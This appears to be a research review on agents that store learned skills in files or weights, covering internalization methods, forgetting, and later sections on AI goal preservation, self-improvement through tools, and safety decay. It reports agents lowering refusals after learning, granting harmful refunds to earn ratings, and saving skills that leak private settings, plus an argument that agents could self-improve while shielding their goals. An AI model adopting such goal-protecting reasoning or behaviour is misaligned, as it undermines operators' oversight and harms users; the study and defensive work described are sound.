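In SIRI, the model writes its own skills. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SIRI*, first train a model by ordinary reinforcement learning until it succeeds fairly often, then have it summarize its successes as short strategies. For each task, the model makes some attempts with the relevant strategies in its context and some without. The difference in average reward is

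Δ = mean reward with skills − mean reward without skills

Suppose a shopping agent averages 0.75 with a strategy and 0.25 without it, so Δ = 0.5. SIRI takes the better actions from the attempts that used the strategy and trains the model to produce them from a prompt that doesn't contain the strategy. If Δ is zero or negative, it copies nothing from that task. It copies only the actions, not the model's reasoning, because the aim is to pass on useful behaviour and not the wording around it.

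Both methods use ALFWorld's simulated household tasks and WebShop, a simulated online shop. SKILL0 also uses a set of questions that require searching for information. The table shows success rates, in percent, where a direct comparison with skills in context exists.

| Method and model size | Task | Trained without skills | Skills in context | After internalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SKILL0, 3 billion weights | ALFWorld | 78.2 | 86.3 | 87.9 |
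| SKILL0, 3 billion weights | WebShop | 56.3 | 64.1 | 66.4 |
| SKILL0, 7 billion weights | WebShop | 59.3 | 71.9 | 74.2 |
| SIRI, 7 billion weights | WebShop | 72.8 | 80.5 | 81.3 |

The internalized models score slightly higher in every row. SKILL0's WebShop test has 128 tasks, so each of its leads there is three tasks. SIRI's scores are consistent with a test of the same size, which would make its lead one task. SIRI's final model also trained for longer than the version that read its skills. Internalization seems to have kept the benefit of the skills without adding to it.

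The earlier version of SIRI did depend on the text of its strategies. When He and colleagues removed that text, its WebShop score fell from 80.5% to 71.9%, slightly below that of the model that had never had any skills. On ALFWorld, the finished model scored 93.0%, compared with 90.8% for training without skills, but they report no score for ALFWorld with the skills still in context.

Lu and colleagues compared SKILL0 with SkillRL, which keeps reading its skills after training. With the larger model, the two scored about the same on ALFWorld (89.8% and 89.9%), and SkillRL did better on the search questions (47.1% against 44.4%). SKILL0's average on those questions was 2.5 points higher than plain GRPO's, but the lead comes entirely from Bamboogle, one of the seven question sets. Averaged over the other six, SKILL0 scored about two points lower than GRPO. A fixed set of habits probably helps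 less with search questions, which can be about anything, than with household tasks, which fall into six recurring types.

The reduction in context is more certain. On WebShop, the smaller SKILL0 model processed about 940 tokens per step with skills in its context and 490 without them. On ALFWorld, it used 380 tokens to SkillRL's 2,210, but part of this much larger reduction comes from turning text into images.

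### Removing the skill from old records

SKILL0 and SIRI need an environment in which the model can try the same task many times, whereas SkillCore needs only records of past work. Liu and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 pick out good sessions in which the agent followed a general-purpose skill, such as a debugging procedure. They then deleted the call that loaded the skill, the skill's text and any remarks about it, but kept the user's request and everything the agent did afterwards. 10,037 edited records passed the checks. Fine-tuning on these records teaches a model to take the same actions without the skill's instructions.

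To test the result, Liu and colleagues stopped 348 recorded sessions just before the agent loaded a skill, then had the original and trained models each continue for up to three turns. Claude compared the two continuations and scored each from 1 to 5. The trained Qwen3-8B won 82.8% of the comparisons and scored an average of 1.23 points (54.4%) higher than the original. Qwen2.5-72B improved by 0.45 points (16.0%) after training, and by 24.8% with twice as much training data.

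But these models had largely stopped opening skill files, including ones they still needed. On 228 tasks that depended on private information or a particular system, the original 8B model called for a skill 50.0% of the time and the trained one 13.2%. For the 72B model, the rate fell from 65.4% to 7.0%. Liu and colleagues corrected this by adding one unedited session to the training data for every four edited ones. The models then called for skills about as often as they had before training, but the gains shrank to 42.8% and 7.3%. The paper's abstract reports both the larger gains and the preserved use of skills, but its experiments don't show any one model achieving both.

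Some of the gain may not come from internalized skill. The trained 8B model won 82.2% of comparisons on tasks whose skills never appeared in its training data, almost the same as its overall rate. It may have learned general good practice from well-chosen sessions, or just learned to start working right away. Training on the same sessions with the skill text left in gave a gain of only 0.42 points, but that model often used one of its three turns to ask for a skill that the test withheld. The test replayed old tool results instead of running the model's actions, so it couldn't measure whether the agent finished the job. It also had no condition in which the model could read the skill, so whether SkillCore works as well as keeping the skill in context can't be judged from the scores.

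### What a file allows that weights don't

None of these three sets of experiments measures what an operator loses by training a skill into the weights. People can read a skill file, delete a line from it or give it to a different model, just as they can with an optimized prompt. Correcting a skill in the weights takes further training, then more tests to check that nothing else changed. Moving it to a new model generally means training again from the skill files or the old records, so an operator who discarded both would have nothing to start from.

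### Forgotten, or only out of reach?

Training a model on new skills can also damage its old ones. Qiu, Tang and colleagues studied this in *When Skills Remain but Access Fails* (2026), using Qwen3-8B and a set of 100 skills in five families, such as language and speech or image and document processing. For each request, the model had to write a plan that named the right tools, filled in their inputs and connected them correctly. A plan with any mistake scored zero.

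The model trained on the language and speech family, then on the next one. Within ten training steps, it could no longer answer any of the 408 test requests from the first family correctly. A repeat of the test added the names of the required skills to each request. The table shows the percentage of plans that were entirely correct with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), GRPO and SKILL0.

| Training method | Right after learning | Steps until the score reached zero | Score at that point with the skill named | Later score with the skill named |
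|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 77.5 | 8 | 77.0 | 58.8 |
| GRPO | 84.3 | 6 | 84.1 | 57.6 |
| SKILL0 | 84.1 | 10 | 77.7 | 0 |

At first, the model still had the skill but used it only when someone named it. With further training on the new family, it began to lose the skill itself. Qiu and colleagues call the first failure addressing forgetting and the second execution forgetting.

The name does give away part of the answer, because the plan has to include the name. To measure how much this helps, the researchers gave the names to the original Qwen3-8B, which had never trained on these skills. It picked the right tool 92.7% of the time but didn't produce a single fully correct plan. The recovered scores must therefore depend on something the trained model had kept. Because the test is so strict, that may include the exact format of a plan as well as the procedure.

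Their remedy, Factorized Skill Memory, trains a separate small set of added weights for each family and then freezes it. A simple text classifier selects which set to switch on for each request. Averaged over two training orders, the system got 66.0% of plans right, compared with 51.6% for the best alternative that kept no old examples. Mixing 100 old examples from each earlier family into the new training did slightly better, at 67.9%.

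Both remedies bring back something internalization was meant to remove. Factorized Skill Memory is in effect a skill library made of weights, so it still has to find the right entry. Its classifier chose the wrong family for about 7% of requests, and perfect choices would have raised the score to 71.8%. An operator can delete a whole family by removing its weights but has no simple way to delete a single skill, and the largest family holds 40. The other remedy, mixing in old examples, requires an external store of them.

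### Text at once, weights now and then

Other systems keep the text and train the model to use it better. *Harness-Model Collaboration for Long-Horizon Continual Learning* (Bi, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes one called HaMo. After each successful example of a task, a language model writes a card with the task, the starting conditions and an outline of the solution. The agent can look up the card on the next task. Much less often, HaMo trains one small set of added weights on selected examples, together with some from earlier tasks.

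The system selects training examples by how widely their cards apply. For each card, it finds the three most similar others, which shows how many tasks each card could help with. It first picks the card that covers the most tasks, then keeps adding the card that covers the most remaining tasks. It stops when further cards add little, so a strategy that appears in many records doesn't need a training example for each one.

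During training, the model reads the relevant cards and learns to use their advice to choose the same next action as the expert. It only has to get better at applying strategies to new objects and circumstances, not memorize the strategies themselves.

Bi and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on ScienceWorld's laboratory tasks, then ALFWorld, then WebShop. When they updated only the weights, the ScienceWorld score fell from 54.0 to 24.6 by the end. With HaMo, it began and ended at 52.4. Compared with the weights-only version, HaMo finished slightly lower on ALFWorld (66.8 against 69.3) and slightly higher on WebShop (59.6 against 58.7). The weights-only version had neither HaMo's cards nor earlier examples in its training, so either could explain why HaMo forgot less. When the training order was different, HaMo's ScienceWorld score fell from 55.2 to 47.4.

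The cards barely helped the untrained model, and on WebShop they lowered its score from 45.7 to 43.4. Raw records of past attempts helped a similar small model far more in Mirtaheri and colleagues' experiments, so outlines may leave out too much. The cards' poor results also suggest that a small model may need training before it can use written advice well.

HaMo has an option to delete cards once the model has trained on the matching examples. Bi and colleagues left it off in all their experiments, so there is no evidence yet that the agent could do without the cards.

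### Does distillation make a gain last?

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Internalizing Agent Experience into Diffusion Model Weights via On-Policy Context Distillation*, used an image-generation agent that rewrites a user's request, checks the resulting image and tries again, while collecting skills for writing better prompts. They trained the image generator to respond to the user's plain request as it would to the agent's improved prompt. Then they deleted the skills and had the agent learn new ones. The scores below are averages over four benchmarks.

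| Set-up | Original generator | Trained generator |
|---|---|---|
| Generator alone | 60.5 | 65.1 |
| With the agent but no skills | 79.3 | 82.3 |
| With the agent and its skills | 81.8 | 84.2 (new skills) |

Training made up for the deleted skills: the agent scored 82.3 without them after training, compared with 81.8 with them before. But training did not replace the agent, since the trained generator on its own kept only 4.6 of the 21.3 points that the agent and its skills had added, or about a fifth. Checking an image and trying again has to happen each time. The new skills helped on average, though they lowered the score on one benchmark from 73.7 to 69.5.

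In all these cases, the gain from a skill had already outlasted the session before anyone trained it in. SIRI's strategies raised its score for as long as they stayed in the context, and a file doesn't change when the model learns something else. The trained version can be more fragile, as when Qiu and colleagues' model lost a whole family of skills within ten steps. Since the gain lasts without distillation, distillation is mainly useful for letting the model apply the skill more dependably and with less computation, because it no longer has to find, open and read it.

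Sometimes training does more than that. Qiu and colleagues also put descriptions of all the skills in the original model's prompt, and it got only 34.1% of plans right, about half the score of the best trained versions. The comparison favours training because those versions had learned from 5,000 worked examples, and a stronger model might have managed with the descriptions alone.

Saving tokens is a weaker reason to train a skill into the weights than it seems. Suppose an agent keeps a 5,000-token skill in its context for all thirty model calls in a task, and the provider caches it after the first call. At the prices in the SpeedRunner experiments, reading the skill costs about 1.5 cents per task. If training and testing the internalized version cost $500, the agent would have to complete about 34,000 tasks to recover the money, and the count would restart whenever the skill or the model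 changed. A company that runs a small model millions of times could recover the $500 quickly, but a team that processes a few hundred invoices a month probably never would.

The best skills to train into the weights are general procedures that rarely change and that an agent needs constantly but often fails to look up. Prices, private interfaces and one customer's rules are better left in files. It makes sense to keep a skill's file even after training, both as a record of what the model was supposed to learn and as material for training the next model.

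## Does learning outside the weights leave an agent's goals and its safety tests intact?

Developers now decide whether a skill stays in a file or goes into the weights. A more capable agent might one day make that choice itself, and it would probably prefer the file if a well-known argument about AI goals is right.

*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) argues that goal-seeking systems will tend to do some of the same things even when their goals are very different. They will tend to improve themselves unless their designers counteract this, because self-improvement helps a chess program win more games and a bookkeeping agent balance more accounts. The paper also argues that almost all such systems will protect their goals from modification. A program that aims to win at chess would win fewer chess games if somebody changed its aim to winning at checkers.

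Retraining brings these two tendencies into conflict, because it can change a system's goals along with its abilities. *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (Salib, 2024) illustrates the danger with an AI that was rewarded only for opening chests in a virtual world, each of which required a key. During training there were always more chests than keys, so collecting every key increased its reward. When researchers put the AI in a world with twice as many keys as chests, it still collected all the keys before opening the last chest. It had learned to value keys for themselves, which became visible only when its surroundings changed.

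An AI that retrained itself could pick up a new goal in the same way. It could not easily check for this beforehand, since its goals are spread over billions of weights that nobody knows how to read. *If Alignment is Hard, then so is Self-Improvement* draws the same conclusion, that an agent should not improve itself unless it can guarantee that the improved version will share its goals. Salib expects AI systems to recognise this risk before they are able to improve themselves, and to solve it only later. He therefore predicts that progress will pause at roughly human level, if the AI systems have their way. (He adds that readers can take his talk of what an AI fears or wants as a metaphor.)

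### The case for improving through tools

A tool seems to offer a way around the conflict. The argument runs as follows:

1. An agent with almost any goal can achieve more of it with greater ability.
2. It will also achieve more of that goal if it goes on pursuing it.
3. Retraining changes the weights, and may change the goal with them.
4. Writing a tool or a skill file leaves the weights as they were.
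5. If the weights stay the same, so do the goals.
6. The agent can therefore improve itself by writing tools without putting its goals at risk.

If this is right, the pause that Salib predicts may come much later or not at all. Salib's paper considers only two ways to improve without training, extra copies and faster hardware. Some readers of his argument objected that a system could add something like a calculator or a search engine without changing its core, much as people do. Such additions can bring more than modest gains. The Darwin Gödel Machine more than doubled its score on a set of coding tasks by rewriting the harness around a frozen model.

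The argument's weak point is its claim that unchanged weights mean unchanged goals, which two of Salib's own examples give reason to doubt. In the first, an AI wants to bend as much metal as possible itself. An exact copy would have the same weights but would want to do the bending itself, so the two would compete for the same metal. In the second, an AI moves to much faster hardware with its weights unchanged. It would then face different opportunities and trade-offs, and Salib thinks it might develop new priorities. A powerful tool could have a similar effect, because it changes which actions are easy.

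A stored file can also change what the agent does more directly, because behaviour depends on context as well as weights. For a shop whose agent starts giving away money after reading its own notes, the agent's goals are whatever it pursues with the files it actually has. One can instead define its goals as everything the weights would lead it to do in every possible context, which no file can alter, but that definition is little help to the shop.

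### What memory does to refusals

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested whether agents become less safe as they learn. They call it "misevolution" when learning changes an agent in ways its developers did not intend, even without an attacker. In two of their experiments, the model stayed frozen and only the text or the program around it changed.

In the first, the coding agent SE-Agent worked on real software bugs for three rounds and wrote down strategies from its attempts. The researchers then gave it requests for harmful programs, with and without those strategies in its context. In the second, the system AFlow searched for a better workflow for programming tasks. The workflow began as a single step that wrote an answer and ended as three independent attempts and a step that chose among them. The table shows percentages of harmful requests.

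| What changed | Model | Refused before | Refused after | Carried out before | Carried out after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written strategies | Qwen3-Coder-480B | 99.4 | 54.4 | 0.6 | 20.6 |
| Workflow | Qwen2.5-72B | 36.3 | 5.6 | 54.4 | 83.1 |

The strategies came from ordinary repair work, and nothing in the workflow looked dangerous. But the search had rewarded complete programs, and the workflow's last step tended to pick the most detailed of the three answers. When the task was harmful, this preference led to more harmful programs. Given one attempt that only printed a message and another that contacted an attacker's server, the last step chose the second.

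The fall in refusals somewhat overstates the damage to SE-Agent, because in about a quarter of cases the agent neither refused nor succeeded. The main comparison also tests strategies only against having no memory. Other text about programming might have had a similar effect by making a harmful request look like an ordinary coding task, so it isn't clear how much of the effect came from the strategies themselves.

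Telling the agent to treat its memories as references and decide for itself raised the refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9%. This instruction is easy to add, but it recovered only a little over a quarter of the loss.

Shao and colleagues found that models also became less safe when their weights were updated through training on data they had generated themselves, even if the data contained nothing explicitly harmful. A short round of extra safety training raised one model's rate of safe answers only from 59.5% to 62.75%. An operator therefore has no reason, from these experiments, to think that moving the learning into the weights would make an agent safer.

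### Refunds and good ratings

The researchers also studied agents that remember which actions earned good feedback. They wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a history of past actions and ratings and a new request. In one case, the past ratings favour calming patients down, but the new patient has been shot. An agent running on Gemini 2.5 Pro offered reassurance and suggested deep breathing.

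In 71.8% of cases on average across seven models, the agents chose an action that had scored well in the past but harmed the user or the business. Without the memory, none of the models ever did so. GPT-5 was consistently the least affected and Gemini 2.5 Pro the most, so a more capable model isn't necessarily more resistant. Asking the agents to treat memories only as references lowered the average to 51.4%.

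The researchers wrote these histories by hand, so the results show that a misleading memory can steer a good model, but not how often an agent would build one by itself. A longer simulation gives some evidence on that. A customer-service agent based on Qwen2.5-72B dealt with simulated users for 100 rounds and took a test of ten requests every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much less safe. The logs showed that it had recently granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and come to associate refunds with good ratings. Each test had only ten requests, so a single request moves the score by ten points, but the logs make this explanation plausible.

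Of these results, this one comes closest to showing a changed goal. The agent acts as though it were seeking high ratings, whatever the cost to the shop. But it might instead mistakenly believe that customers who write in usually deserve refunds. One could test which explanation is right by telling the agent that a particular refund is unjustified and will lose the shop money. An agent with the mistaken belief should then refuse the refund, while one that wants the rating may still grant it.

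The coding agent, by contrast, became more willing to do what somebody asked, and nothing suggests that it set out to do harm. No agent in these experiments tried to protect its new behaviour, which Omohundro's argument predicts it would do if that behaviour were a goal of its own. In the 40 hand-written cases, removing the memory alone brought the unsafe rate back to zero.

### Tools with holes in them

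A tool can also cause harm even when the agent's goals and willingness to refuse stay the same. Shao and colleagues gave agents 25 pairs of tasks, each pair designed around a known type of security flaw. In one pair, the agent first had to unpack an archive into a folder and could save a tool for this. It then had to unpack a second archive, which might contain a file whose path led to a sensitive system location outside that folder. A tool that doesn't check file paths could overwrite system files.

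Across eight models, the agents acted unsafely on the second task in an average of 65.5% of cases, ranging from 56% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 76% for GPT-4o. In 34.5% of cases, the stored tool was faulty. In another 31.0%, the tool was sound but the agent used it carelessly, for example by leaving out a check. The researchers don't report how often the same agents would have made such mistakes when writing fresh code for the second task. The figures therefore don't show that saving tools made the agents less safe, although saving a faulty tool can cause the same mistake to recur many times.

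Some tools become unsafe only when the agent uses them in a new setting. In one example, an agent wrote a program that removed names, phone numbers and similar details from customer records, then used it on medical records. The program left in ages and postal codes, which someone might use to identify a patient.

### Does the harm last into a new session?

Later research partly confirms these results. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) followed agents in a simulated household and on the web, and regularly measured how often attacks on them succeeded. All their stored experience came from harmless tasks. In the household, attacks succeeded more often soon after the agents began to learn, and the rate stayed high. No model returned to its original level of safety, and in runs of more than 800 steps safety kept declining.

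*Practice Makes Unsafe* covers skill files in particular. In one example, a user asks a coding agent to add a script that sends a project's private settings to a team address whenever someone saves a new version, and to make this the standard procedure. The agent saves the procedure as a skill. Much later, someone asks only for the standard scripts in a fresh copy of the project, and the agent installs one that sends the settings to the same outside address. Without the saved skill, the agent handles the second request safely.

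The benchmark contains 25 sequences of 21 tasks each. The first 18 tasks alternate between harmful and harmless in blocks of three, with updates to the skill library after each block. The software discards everything except the library between tasks. The last three tasks are harmless and run in a new session, so any harm there that doesn't also occur in runs without learning must come from the stored skills.

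The researchers tried 21 combinations of agent and learning method, all with the same model, MiniMax-M2.7. All 21 wrote unsafe skills, 19 retrieved them in the new session, and 15 then caused harm there. Averaged over all the combinations, harm occurred in 13.1% of the new tasks. When they replaced the harmful blocks with harmless ones, the figure fell to 1.5%.

This finding may be compatible with the household result, in which harmless experience was enough to make agents less safe, because the two experiments measure different things. An agent that has done a lot of harmless work may give in more easily to an attack and still do no harm when it gets an ordinary request. Rates may also vary around the 1.5% average. In a closer look at two combinations, *Practice Makes Unsafe* found harm in 16.0% of new tasks before the agents had any harmful experience. That rose to 35.3% after three harmful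 tasks and 41.3% after nine, so most of the increase came with the first three.

### Reading, comparing and deleting files

Skill files are easier to read than weights, which also helps with safety. A person can open the skill for saving project versions, see the outside address and delete that line. An operator can run the same safety tests with and without the library, and restore the old version if the new one is worse.

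The same advantage matters for the argument about goals. After an agent retrains itself, the new version may not want to change back. If the agent saves what it learns in a file instead, its original weights remain, and a session that never loads the file can judge how the file affects sessions that do. This makes a mistake much easier to undo, though it doesn't show that tools leave goals unchanged. An agent that wanted to keep its goals would still have reason to prefer files to retraining, provided that it tested them first and could remove them.

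Some systems already keep old versions of their skills. *MemSkill* (2026) describes an agent that saves a snapshot of its skills after each round of changes and returns to the best earlier snapshot if the new skills do worse. But it judges skills by performance, so, like SkillOpt's gate, it could keep a skill that finishes more tasks by leaking data.

Checking skills automatically can also help. *Practice Makes Unsafe* introduces SafeEvolve, a system in which one model checks each new skill for unsafe passages and another may delete or narrow them but never add text. The system also tracks which skills an agent had loaded when harm occurred, and retires those with the worst records. A variant, SafeEvolve-UP, takes more care to preserve the useful parts of a skill. The table compares both versions with other protections on one agent, OpenClaw, as percentages in the new session.

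| Protection | Tasks that retrieved an unsafe skill | Tasks with harm | Ordinary work completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.3 | 21.3 | 53.3 |
| Same controls, but judging only usefulness | 30.7 | 8.0 | 72.0 |
| SecureClaw, a rule-based security audit | 24.7 | 4.7 | 60.0 |
| SafeEvolve | 8.7 | 4.0 | 40.7 |
| SafeEvolve-UP | 11.3 | 5.3 | 52.0 |

SafeEvolve was by far the best at keeping unsafe skills out of use, but the agent then finished less of its ordinary work. SecureClaw reduced harm almost as much, and the agent got more done. Each figure covers 150 attempts (75 tasks with each of two learning methods), so the difference in harm between SafeEvolve and SecureClaw is a single attempt. An operator could reasonably start with SecureClaw, the simpler audit.

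Human inspection has limits that these figures don't capture. A person could read SpeedRunner's library of about 22 functions in an afternoon, but CodeSkillBank has more than a million entries, which would take about eight years of full-time work at one minute each. Unsafe skills also often look legitimate. The unsafe steps in the OpenClaw experiments included sending settings to a "team address", which sounds like something a team might want. A model rated how legitimate the unsafe steps would look to a reviewer, and the average was 3.9 out of 5.

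Reviewing each file separately also misses harm that comes from how an agent uses it. In almost half of the unsafe cases in Shao and colleagues' archive experiment and others like it, the tool itself had no flaw. A reviewer would have to check the agent's actions as well as its library.

Skills from outside sources are harder still, because whoever wrote them may have deliberately hidden something harmful. Shao and colleagues planted malicious code in eight popular software projects, producing 371 test samples, and asked agents to turn the projects into tools. The best of six models refused only 7.3% of the time. Adding one sentence that explicitly instructed it to check whether the project was safe raised its refusal rate to 69.0%, but nearly a third of the malicious samples would still have entered the store.

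### Measuring what a model gains after training

If an agent's abilities and behaviour can change while its weights stay fixed, a safety test done before release may soon be out of date. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) raised this problem in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* for what they call post-training enhancements, which include tools, better prompts, agent harnesses, ways of choosing among several answers, and some cheap forms of fine-tuning.

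Benchmarks use different scales, so it is hard to say whether ten points on one are worth more than five on another. Davidson and colleagues convert them all into training compute. Suppose a model trained with compute C scores p on its own and p* with the enhancement. They estimate how much compute C′ it would take to train a model that scores p* without any help. The compute-equivalent gain is then

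CEG = C′ / C

If each tenfold increase in training compute adds b points to the score, this becomes

CEG = 10^((p* − p) / b)

For example, if training with ten times the compute adds 10 points to a benchmark score and a tool adds 7, the tool raises the score about as much as training with five times the compute (10^0.7 ≈ 5).

"AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining" measures each enhancement by the increase in training compute that would improve a model equally. Most of the enhancements it examined were equivalent to more than 5 times the compute, and some to more than 20 times. Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion weights that learned to use tools such as a calculator and a search engine, beat GPT-3 on several benchmarks, although GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train. Teaching Toolformer to use the tools took about 0.1% of the compute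 used in its original training. Showing a model a few solved examples needs no training, and on one set of language tasks it was equivalent to more than 26 times the compute.

The measure produces enormous gains when extra training barely helps on a benchmark, because b is then close to zero. With b = 1, the same 7-point improvement would count as ten million times the compute. In one case, Davidson and colleagues estimated a gain of 1.2 million, which they consider implausible. The measure also doesn't work for agents that run code or keep files, since no amount of training lets a bare model do either. Davidson and colleagues suggest comparing one agent design with another instead. Their figures come from other people's experiments with models that are now old, so the gains are mainly of historical interest. The policy problem they identified, however, has become more pressing.

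Few companies can afford to train a leading model. Davidson and colleagues quote an estimate of $50 million in computing costs for GPT-4. But almost anyone with access to a model can add tools to it, so the researchers propose a "safety buffer", in which developers apply protective measures at a lower level of ability than the one that seems dangerous. For example, if a developer considers a model dangerous once it solves 50% of a set of hacking tasks, and expects later enhancements to add 15 points, it would apply its protections at 35%.

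The right size for the buffer is hard to choose. A 15-point buffer would have been far too small for the Darwin Gödel Machine, which gained 30 points on the coding tasks that guided its search. The size is even harder to estimate for an agent that writes its own skills, because the agent may improve without anyone outside it deciding to enhance it.

### One model, two scores

The clearest recent example of a harness changing a result comes from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games whose rules and aims the player has to work out. In September 2026, ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses. The headline scores were 62.7% and 99.9% (ARC Prize, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*).

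The Standard harness is the same for every company's models. It provides all the information needed to solve each game, and the model selects which notes to carry forward. The Provider Adapter uses features that OpenAI built for Astra. It keeps the model's internal reasoning from one request to the next and compresses long conversations so earlier work stays available. ARC Prize ran both at several levels of reasoning effort.

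| Reasoning effort | Score with Standard harness (%) | Score with Provider Adapter (%) | Cost with Standard harness (thousand dollars) | Cost with Provider Adapter (thousand dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7 | 98.6 | 26 | 17 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 | 37 | 18 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 | 41 | 19 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 | 48 | 19 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 | 38 | 21 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 | 50 | 23 |

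The two headline scores come from different levels of effort, but the gap is just as large at the same level. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness and the most effort. Extra computation can't explain this, because the adapter runs were cheaper at every level of effort and used 49% fewer tokens on the games that Astra solved with both setups.

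A score on this benchmark therefore measures a model and its harness together. Many news reports ignored this and compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, which had used the Standard harness. TNW admits that it made the same mistake. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the company had already tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's scores in July by changing the harness to let the model retain its reasoning and compress long conversations.

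These two harnesses don't test a skill library, because they preserve only the model's work on the current game. A separate experiment with a third harness, PRO-LONG, comes closer. Astra could run its own code in this harness, and it wrote a set of tools for each game. In a maze with guards and moving patrols, it first wrote a program to find routes, then others for combat, for predicting the patrols, and for checking its predictions against what happened. ARC Prize treats results from this harness as the joint performance of the model and its tools.

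The adapter also shows that people can't always read a record kept outside the weights. ARC Prize could read the notes that Astra kept with the Standard harness. Astra scored much higher with the adapter, but ARC Prize couldn't read the reasoning that the adapter preserved.

### What a safety test would have to include

How often an agent causes harm also depends on more than its model. All the agents in *Practice Makes Unsafe* ran on MiniMax-M2.7. With the learning method EvoSkill, they caused harm in 25% to 31% of the new tasks, whichever harness they used. With SkillOpt, they caused harm in none of them, according to the main judge. A safety score for the model alone could not have predicted either result.

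A more useful test would cover the model, the harness and a store that has been in use for some time. Following the method of the misevolution experiments, testers could let the agent learn from a series of tasks, clear everything except the store, and then test the agent in a new session. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) already includes tests of memory and tools, based on Shao and colleagues' work, in a wider assessment of risks from advanced AI.

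A developer can't test every store, because each customer's agent will build a different one. It could test a sample of stores that agents built from varied work, including some with harmful requests. These tests would measure how safely the agent learns, but they would still miss rare events, such as the one well-rated refund that came shortly before the customer-service agent's collapse. Operators would therefore need to repeat a short set of safety tests after the harness changes or the store grows substantially, and keep the last version that passed.
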